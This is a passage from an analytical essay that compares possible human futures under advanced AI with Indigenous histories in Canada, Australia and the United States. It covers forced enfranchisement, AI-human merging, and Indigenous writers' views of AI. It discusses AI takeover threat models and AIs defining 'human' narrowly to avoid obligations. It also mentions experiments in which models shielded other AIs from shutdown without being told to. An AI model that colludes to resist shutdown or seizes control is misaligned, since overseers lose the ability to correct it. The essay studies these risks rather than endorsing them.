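Officials responded to the lack of interest with compulsion. An 1876 law enfranchised Indians who earned a university degree or became doctors, lawyers or clergymen, even if they didn't want it. In 1884 councils lost the power to block an application by withholding land. A 1920 amendment let the government enfranchise people against their will, and according to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government sometimes threatened activists with this. One was Frederick Loft, who founded the League of Indians of Canada. The number of enfranchisements eventually rose, but Kirkby reports that 5,449 of the 7,725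 cases between 1955 and 1965 were involuntary. Typically these were the wives and children of men who had applied. Parliament abolished the procedure in 1985.

### Exemption in Australia

An Australian exemption certificate released its holder from a state's protection law. Queensland introduced certificates in 1897, Western Australia in 1905 and New South Wales in 1943 (Ellinghaus, 2007, *Strategies of Elimination*). Applicants in New South Wales had to declare that they had no convictions in the past two years. The police and welfare officers then reported on each applicant's skin color, savings, drinking, morals and housekeeping.

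A certificate allowed its holder to leave the state, drink alcohol and draw an old-age pension, according to the Australian history website Find and Connect. Some people applied because they hoped it would stop officials from taking their children. But holders could not enter a reserve, even to visit relatives, and could lose the certificate, which many called a "dog tag", for getting drunk or arguing with an official.

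The New South Wales board approved about 80 percent of the applications it decided between 1944 and 1954, but few people applied. Ellinghaus cites 1,500 applications in about twenty years, from a population of 14,000. Cyril Coaby, an Aboriginal man from South Australia, never applied because the document said he would "cease to be an Aboriginal", which he considered an insult to his mother.

Western Australia seldom granted exemptions. Haebich, Kickett and Colbung (2023), in *Exemption and Nyungar Letters in the West Australian Archives*, tell the story of John Parfitt, a 22-year-old footballer who wrote to the government in 1910. He wanted to drink with his friends in the local hotel, which later hung his photograph on its wall. The chief protector treated the letter as a request for exemption and told the local constable that he would not consider it without very strong reasons. The constable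 gave none, and Parfitt's request was refused.

Those who did get certificates remained "permanently on approval". Officials threatened one man for meeting his brother and penalized two others for playing football with the local Aboriginal team. Only 41 exemptions were in force in 1923. From 1944 the state also offered citizenship certificates, which gave more rights. Applicants had to have cut ties with other Aboriginal people, except close family, at least two years before applying, and the state could still revoke the certificate.

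Exemption also affected people who had never asked for it. In 1935 South Australian officials expelled a couple from all the state's reserves for misconduct and told them they would probably be exempted, which would bar them from living with other Aboriginal people. Eddie Sansbury had to leave the mission where he was born and had worked to get his pension. When critics complained that most Aboriginal people could not get federal benefits, the federal government could blame the states for not exempting more people.

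### What would make an exit real?

An exit from protected status is worth taking only if the dominant society accepts the people who take it and cannot revoke that acceptance later. The sacrifice must be bearable, and people who refuse must remain as safe as they were before the offer.

Canadian enfranchisement was permanent, but most people thought it required them to give up too much, and refusing became riskier as the government grew impatient. Australian exemption could end at any time and often separated people from their families. It did not bring full acceptance either, since exempt people in Western Australia still could not vote.

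Refusal was especially unsafe in the United States. In 1917 a federal board interviewed Cheyenne and Arapaho people in Oklahoma to decide who was "competent" to own land without the government's protection. About 87 percent said they did not want this status, but the board gave it to a tenth of those who refused. Evidence was already growing that most people who received it soon lost their land.

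Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. The Moravians required applicants to give up their share of the band's money, which protected those who stayed but made leaving more expensive.

### Interfaces, enhancement and uploading

People could merge with AI in several ways. A brain-computer interface exchanges signals with the brain and might one day link a person's thinking directly to an AI. Cognitive enhancement would improve the brain itself, for example with drugs or genetic changes. Uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software.

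As of late 2026, brain implants, drugs and mind uploading do not let anyone keep up with AI. Brain implants are still mainly medical devices, some of which help paralyzed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil have only modest effects on healthy people. Nobody has uploaded a human mind. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

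AI could greatly speed up this research. But if people needed a superintelligence to develop this way out of protected status, it could set the terms.

Acceptance would also be easy to withdraw, because a person with an implant depends on whoever maintains it. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. An upload would be far more dependent, because whoever controlled the computer could pause, edit or delete it. It might also have no body to return to if acceptance were withdrawn, whereas an Aboriginal man who lost his certificate could at least go back to his family.

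### Could upgraded humans stay useful?

Guive Assadi's case for property rights relies on AIs expecting to become obsolete one day. Someone might object that AIs could avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. In the AXRP interview, Assadi asks why humans couldn't then upgrade themselves too and keep working.

Daniel Filan replies that AIs will probably be easier to upgrade than humans. Engineers can record everything an AI learned from, examine each of its artificial neurons, and design future AIs to be easy to improve, which evolution did not do with brains. Guive points out that an upload would also be software, so it should have similar advantages. Filan agrees that an upload would count as human in his view, but thinks it might still be hard to improve because it would copy a brain that nobody designed. He calls this very speculative, especially since AI developers have so far mostly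 made their systems bigger and more confusing.

Filan's argument seems stronger, because a merged person would have to compete with AIs that had no human part to support. Suppose an AI produces 100 units a day alone and 101 when linked to a person, whose brain takes 2 units a day to run. An employer would do better with the AI alone. To stay employed, the person would have to keep adding more than 2 units a day, no matter how good the AI became.

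An upgrade could be valuable even if it didn't lead to a job. People who thought faster might be able to check for themselves what a treaty with AIs said, instead of relying on other AIs to explain it.

### Consent under pressure

Humans might also merge because competition from expansionist AIs left them no good alternative. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes people who are "ambiguously-consensually-uploaded" and others who leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like.

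Such pressure can build even if nobody threatens anyone. Suppose 100 people value staying as they are at different amounts, from 1 unit for the first person to 100 for the last. Merging is worth 1.5 units to each of them, and everyone who merges makes life 1 unit worse for each person who hasn't, perhaps by outbidding them for land. The first person merges because 1.5 is more than 1. Staying is now worth only 1 unit to the second person, who merges too, and the same happens to each person in turn until all 100 have merged. Everyone agreed to merge, but 99 of them would have been better off if nobody had.

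A little protection for those who refuse could stop this. If staying were worth 6 instead of 5 to the fifth person, the process would end after four people. The Canadian bands that kept surveyors off their reserves were trying to prevent something similar, since each man who left would have taken land from the rest.

In notes for Redwood Research estimating deaths from an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt counts uploaded people as dead if they didn't consent and would reject the upload on reflection, even if the copy runs perfectly. People who consent, or would accept it on reflection, count as alive. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brains to approve of it would also have killed them.

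The death toll from forced uploading depends heavily on how death is defined. Suppose an AI uploaded all 8 billion people by force and 30 percent of them would reject this on reflection. Under Greenblatt's rule, 2.4 billion people would have died. The toll would be zero if people counted as alive whenever their minds were still running, and 8 billion if survival required a living body.

Greenblatt's rule respects people's own judgment, but someone would have to work out what they would think on reflection. An AI might be biased toward uploading because it takes fewer resources than keeping bodies alive, and the AI could edit the uploads until they approved. It would be better to ask people beforehand, while they could still safely say no.

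### Merging as a good future

Some people would want to merge even if nothing pushed them to. An upload could keep backups, might live for thousands of years, and could come to understand things no human brain can. Raemon recalls that when people call a future of very different minds horrifying, Robin Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing.

People can oppose assimilation without opposing change. According to *The Indian Act*, First Nations in Canada generally welcomed plans for schools in the 1840s because they thought education would help their children live alongside settlers. They turned against the plans when they saw that the aim was assimilation. People could similarly want better memories and longer lives without wanting AIs to decide what they become.

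People who are hopeful about uploading assume that a person consists of memories, character and plans, whatever these run on. If they are right, a person could survive uploading much as a child survives growing up. But if a person is a living body, the upload is only a copy, and the original dies if the scan destroys the brain.

If a scan left the original person unharmed, the original and the upload would remember the same childhood but live separate lives afterward, so it is hard to see how both could be the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this matters less than it seems, because what we should care about in survival is the continuity of our mental lives, which both would have. Someone who merged with AI gradually would avoid this problem, but the AI might end up doing nearly all the thinking.

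The hopeful view also assumes that merged minds would be conscious. Raemon thinks this is possible but not guaranteed. A calculator multiplies without experiencing anything, and minds under heavy competition might likewise come to think mostly in whatever way was most efficient, whether or not it involved experience.

Merging with AI could end humanity as a group even if every person survived. The Wyandots who took enfranchisement kept their lives and owned land, and Solomon White prospered, but their band eventually ceased to exist in Canadian law. Someone who cares only about individuals might see no loss in that. Many of the bands that rejected the same offer wanted their nations to continue, and people could likewise want humanity to continue, even if merging were perfectly safe for each of them.

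## What do Indigenous thinkers say about AI risk and about this comparison?

Many of the Indigenous nations that refused to dissolve themselves still exist, and some of their members write about AI. Some of these writers start by asking how people should treat AI, rather than whether AI will treat people as settlers treated Indigenous peoples.

### AI as a relative

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues reply to a manifesto in which Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, put human flourishing first. They think this keeps humans too firmly at the center. Many Indigenous traditions count animals, plants and stones as relatives, and Lewis and his colleagues suggest including AI among these relatives instead of treating it as a tool or a slave. They stress that they do not speak for their communities.

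Noelani Arista, who is Hawaiian, retells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into the taro plant. A brother born later received the same name. People care for the plant as family, and it feeds them. Arista contrasts this relationship with using AI as a tool, which increases only its developers' *mana* (power or prestige).

Suzanne Kite, who draws on Lakota thought, points out that AI is made of minerals as well as code, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines they come from. The Lakota have a ceremony for making someone a relative, and whoever asks for it is expected to give a feast and be generous with their possessions.

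Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, whether he would accept an AI as kin. Goulet said he would, though he noted that he would not treat a baby giraffe exactly as he treats his baby grandchild. He explained that a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. But when Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner party in 2018, most of his guests, who came from several Native nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote to him that AI was already an exploitative technology.

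Pechawis fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" that act on the values behind past genocides, with even less accountability to the public. He does not fear a rogue AI like Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

In this scenario the AIs do what their owners want, and some humans use them to gain power over others, so it is not an AI takeover as Redwood Research defines one. This danger and rogue AI could both be real. Pechawis may dismiss rogue AI too quickly, given the later experiments in which models protected other AIs from shutdown without being told to.

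Kinship has an advantage over Geoffrey Hinton's idea of AI mothers because adult relatives owe something to each other, while a mother's authority over a baby is one-way. But it is difficult to get the stronger side to accept the relationship. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples around the Great Lakes that includes the Potawatomi, used to turn strangers into allies by making them kin. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte suggests that his ancestors were surprised when American settlers claimed their land and saw no need for such ties. Humans would therefore have to teach AIs to regard them as relatives while humans can still influence what AIs learn.

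Pechawis suggests that Indigenous people build their own AI, with programming languages grounded in their ways of understanding. He concedes that they could produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, because they make up about 5 percent of Canada's population and 2 percent of the United States'. He also imagines inviting curious AIs to learn Indigenous languages and perhaps join ceremonies. This would work only if the AIs were curious, but Indigenous people would not need to own them.

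### A range of answers

Lewis also edited the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), produced by the working group of the same name. The paper grew out of 20 months of discussion among people from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, according to Davidson (2020). The group asked what relationship people should have with AI, and how AI could help humans and nonhumans flourish. It offers the paper as a starting point for designers and warns that reading it does not replace building relationships with particular communities, each of which will have its own approach.

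The contributors see both promise and danger. According to the University of Oregon's *Indigenous Protocol and AI*, Ashley Cordes, who is Coquille, describes how AI and blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records, could help Indigenous communities run businesses and strengthen their sovereignty. In the chapter *AI*, Hēmi Whaanga asks whether AI will be "the New Colonizer".

The comparison with reservations usually casts AI as the settlers. Cordes sees AI as closer to the printing press that the Cherokee used for their newspaper, an outside technology that a weaker people can use for its own purposes. Humans facing hostile AIs might also have AI tools, but unlike a printing press, those tools might side with the hostile AIs.

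### A dystopia that has already happened

Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) is about climate change, but its argument applies to other forecasts of disaster. Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have already been through the collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and cultural loss that many people dread, and that their ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia. For example, when the United States moved some of the Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, they had to adapt to a new climate and lost contact with many of the plants and animals they knew.

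Whyte then asks what those ancestors would find most wrong with it. He thinks they would notice that women had lost authority, that people and nations no longer dealt with each other by consent and trust, and that nonhumans hardly counted in human affairs. He doubts they would point to the lost species or to ceremonies that people now perform differently. He calls this exercise speculative and admits that the ancestors had flaws.

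Humans living under AI could use the same exercise to judge their own position, by asking what people in 2026 would notice about their lives. Those people might notice that nobody could refuse anything important. In that case, the humans' health, wealth and artistic output would be a poor guide to how they were doing, even if it had convinced them that nothing was wrong.

This would work only if they remembered what life had been like before. An AI guardian might discourage them from remembering, as Robinson did through his newspaper at Wybalenna.

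### Living peoples as a warning

One objection to comparing humanity's future with reservations is that doing so turns living people into a cautionary tale for somebody else. A writer who says "this could happen to us" assumes that it has not happened to any reader. Whyte cites research by Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, who find that stories of apocalypse often blame "a universal human frailty" and leave out the people responsible for colonialism.

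Someone could reply that a forecast about conquest would be worse if it ignored the peoples who know most about being conquered. Indigenous writers also draw such parallels themselves. Whyte mentions an essay by Cutcha Risling Baldy that compares colonialism to the zombie series *The Walking Dead*. Much of the objection therefore concerns how respectfully writers make the comparison. They can address this by naming the nations they discuss, getting their histories right and reading what their members have written.

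But the objection is also factually right that humanity consists of many peoples with different amounts of power to lose, and this could change a forecast. Suppose that, because of AI, one person in every hundred receives 99,901 units a year and the other 99 receive 1 unit each. The average income is 1,000, so a forecast that humans will be rich would be correct on average but wrong for 99 percent of them. Anyone forecasting a human enclave should specify which humans they mean, since some might own the AIs while others lived on whatever the owners left them.

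### The Xhosa did not vanish

A more serious problem is the habit of writing about Indigenous peoples as if they had died out. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, trace it partly to James Fenimore Cooper, whose novels include *The Last of the Mohicans*. Cooper published his frontier series between 1823 and 1841, set it between 1740 and 1804, and had his Native characters fade away. Readers could therefore feel sorry for people who seemed to be gone already, while the United States was still removing the eastern nations from their land. Colonists told a similar story when they falsely called Truganini the last Aboriginal Tasmanian.

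The same habit appears in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), an essay about AI by Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The essay discusses a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl of about fifteen, reported that the ancestors would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit writes that the belief "died with the community that it destroyed".

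He uses this to explain what has limited harmful ideas so far. A disease that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading, and an idea that destroys everyone who believes it should disappear too. But a disease that lives mainly in one species can keep spreading no matter how many of another species it kills. If ideas came to spread mainly among AIs, they could likewise become very harmful to humans and keep spreading.

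The Xhosa survived the famine, though the population of British Kaffraria, a colony on their land, fell from 105,000 to fewer than 27,000. A commenter pointed out that more than 9 million Xhosa people are alive today, which makes them South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Nelson Mandela, who became the country's president in 1994, was Xhosa.

Nongqawuse's followers stopped believing her prophecy because everyone could see that it had failed. They expected a blood-red sun on February 18, 1857, but it did not appear. They first blamed the minority who had refused to kill their cattle, but later turned against her.

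Correcting the numbers also suggests a different safeguard. If harmful ideas disappear only when they kill their believers, humans have little protection once AIs can keep the ideas alive. But if survivors can recognize that an idea has failed and give it up, humans keep some protection for as long as they can see the results and are free to change their minds. Another commenter suggests that ideas that do no immediate, visible damage could get past this safeguard. For example, people can tell that a prophecy has failed when the dead don't rise on the promised day, but a promise that merging with AI will eventually make people wiser sets no date for judging it.

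Kulveit's main argument still holds after the correction. He expects most harmful ideas to be unlike the cattle-killing, and worries more about ideas that persuade people to hand over their resources, perhaps to AIs they have come to see as humanity's rightful successors. He also expects people to feel fine about it, because they will have learned from their culture to see giving up power as good. Asking what earlier generations would have noticed, as Whyte does, is a partial defense against that.

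Kulveit mentions that disease was killing the cattle and that the Xhosa hoped to expel the British, but he says little about the conquest. Settlers were taking Xhosa land, and Nongqawuse's parents had died during a war with the colony that ended in 1853. The cattle disease may have arrived with European herds. Like the Ghost Dance, Nongqawuse's prophecy appealed to people who had few other hopes.

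The Ghost Dance could also change a forecast, because officials mistook that peaceful movement for an uprising. Humans who had lost most of their power to AIs might turn to desperate movements of their own, and the AIs in charge might make the same mistake.

The vanishing story also makes conquered peoples look passive. Leaving out their resistance and lawsuits would give rulers credit for rights that Indigenous people won themselves. A forecaster who made this mistake would overestimate how much an AI's goodwill could achieve if humans did nothing.

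### Reservations as homes

Unlike many descriptions of reservations, Whyte's account of the Menominee reservation in Wisconsin covers more than confinement and poverty, though he does not play down how the reservation came about. The Menominee once moved with the seasons across about 10 million acres. The United States left them a reservation about one-fiftieth that size and later ended its recognition of their government for a time.

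In the nineteenth century the Menominee began building a timber business that could last on this smaller area. They harvest the forest without clearing it, and it still has a wide variety of plants and animals. Many Menominee use the forest for ceremonies, family outings and gathering food. They speak of old maples as elders that people can learn from. Jeff Grignon, a Menominee man who helps regenerate the forest, and Robin Kimmerer say of it, "It's a home." The tribe's college holds international conferences on climate change.

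The government did confine people to reservations, but "cage" is an inaccurate description of a reservation like the Menominee's today. "Preserved but powerless" is also inaccurate, because the Menominee make many of the decisions about their own land, although they cannot overrule Congress.

This affects how much an enclave might be worth to humans. Forecasts tend to describe its size and what its residents could consume. The Menominee managed their forest well because they could decide together how to use it and valued it as more than timber. Humans who governed a small territory might be better off than humans with a much larger income and nothing to govern. However, the United States eventually accepted Menominee self-government, and an AI might not accept human self-government.

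Kulveit and colleagues avoid the story that Indigenous peoples vanished, describing Indigenous cultures in North America as both flourishing and marginalized. But they credit the flourishing to modern tools and technology and leave out Indigenous governments. Changes in the law mattered too. From 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast at which Pacific coast peoples give away property. Better cameras and websites would have helped the potlatch less if it were still illegal.

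Their example also doesn't match their forecast. They expect human influence to keep shrinking as AI takes over cultural life, but Indigenous peoples in North America have more influence now than in 1900, though much less than in 1700. If Indigenous cultures are flourishing partly because Indigenous peoples regained some power, they are weak evidence that human culture would flourish while humans were losing power.

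### Is this decolonization as a metaphor?

Tuck and Yang, an Indigenous scholar and a settler scholar, object to people who speak of "decolonizing" schools or minds when they mean improving them. They argue that decolonization means returning Indigenous land, and that using the word for other good causes lets settlers feel better without giving anything up. They say the phrase "We are all colonized" may be true but suggests that nobody is a settler.

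Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Kulveit's essay on the Xhosa proposes to decolonize anything, so the strict form of the objection does not apply to them. The warning comes closer to applying. A writer who says that AI will colonize humanity casts the Sioux and the current owners of the Black Hills as fellow victims, and leaves out the question of who should own the hills. The obvious reply is that people can study why treaties failed and also support returning land. The objection is mainly about what the comparison is used to excuse, so accepting it would not change how likely an AI takeover is.

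However, Tuck and Yang distinguish colonizers who mainly take things away, such as tea, minerals or workers, from settlers, who come to stay and make the land their home. Britain eventually left India, for example, while American settlers stayed on the Great Plains. If an AI economy moved its industry into space, humans on Earth might have better prospects than the nations on reservations had, because the AIs ruling them would not be living on their land. But AIs could still ruin Earth from a distance, since a swarm of solar collectors could block its sunlight.

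Tuck and Yang also discuss who counts as Native. The United States has often used "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Native. Under a one-quarter rule, someone with four Native grandparents qualifies. If that person and each later generation have children with people who have no Native ancestry, the grandchildren still qualify, but the great-grandchildren are one-eighth Native and do not. By contrast, American law often classed people as Black if they had any African ancestor. Tuck and Yang quote the historian Patrick Wolfe's explanation that slave owners grew richer by having more slaves, while settlers gained when fewer people had a claim to the land.

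AIs that owed land or income to humans would have the same reason to define "human" narrowly. They could exclude people with brain implants, for example, then people with edited genes. If most people gradually adopted such changes, the number of humans with a claim could fall to zero even if nobody died. A treaty with AIs should therefore define who counts as human and let humans decide the doubtful cases, as many Native nations now decide their own membership.

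### Attention to present harms

Others object that talk of a distant AI takeover draws attention away from what is happening to Indigenous peoples now. The mines that concern Kite are one example, and data centers are another. In January 2025, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta publicly opposed plans for an enormous AI data center on the nation's traditional territory and complained that the province had not consulted his people.

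Critics who do not write as members of Indigenous nations often make a broader case. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac find colonial patterns in low-paid data labeling and in companies' practice of testing systems on people in poorer countries. These inequalities are real, but they need not involve anyone's land, so Tuck and Yang would probably object to calling a remedy for them decolonization.

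The objection is about priorities, and it has some force because money and political attention are limited. It does not show that the forecasts are wrong, since present and future harms can both be real. But these harms are connected if Pechawis is right that AI will act on the values of the governments and companies that build it. In that case, how those governments and companies treat the Sturgeon Lake Cree is evidence of how they would treat other people who stood in their way once AI had made them more powerful. It is weaker evidence of how AIs would act if they escaped their makers' control.
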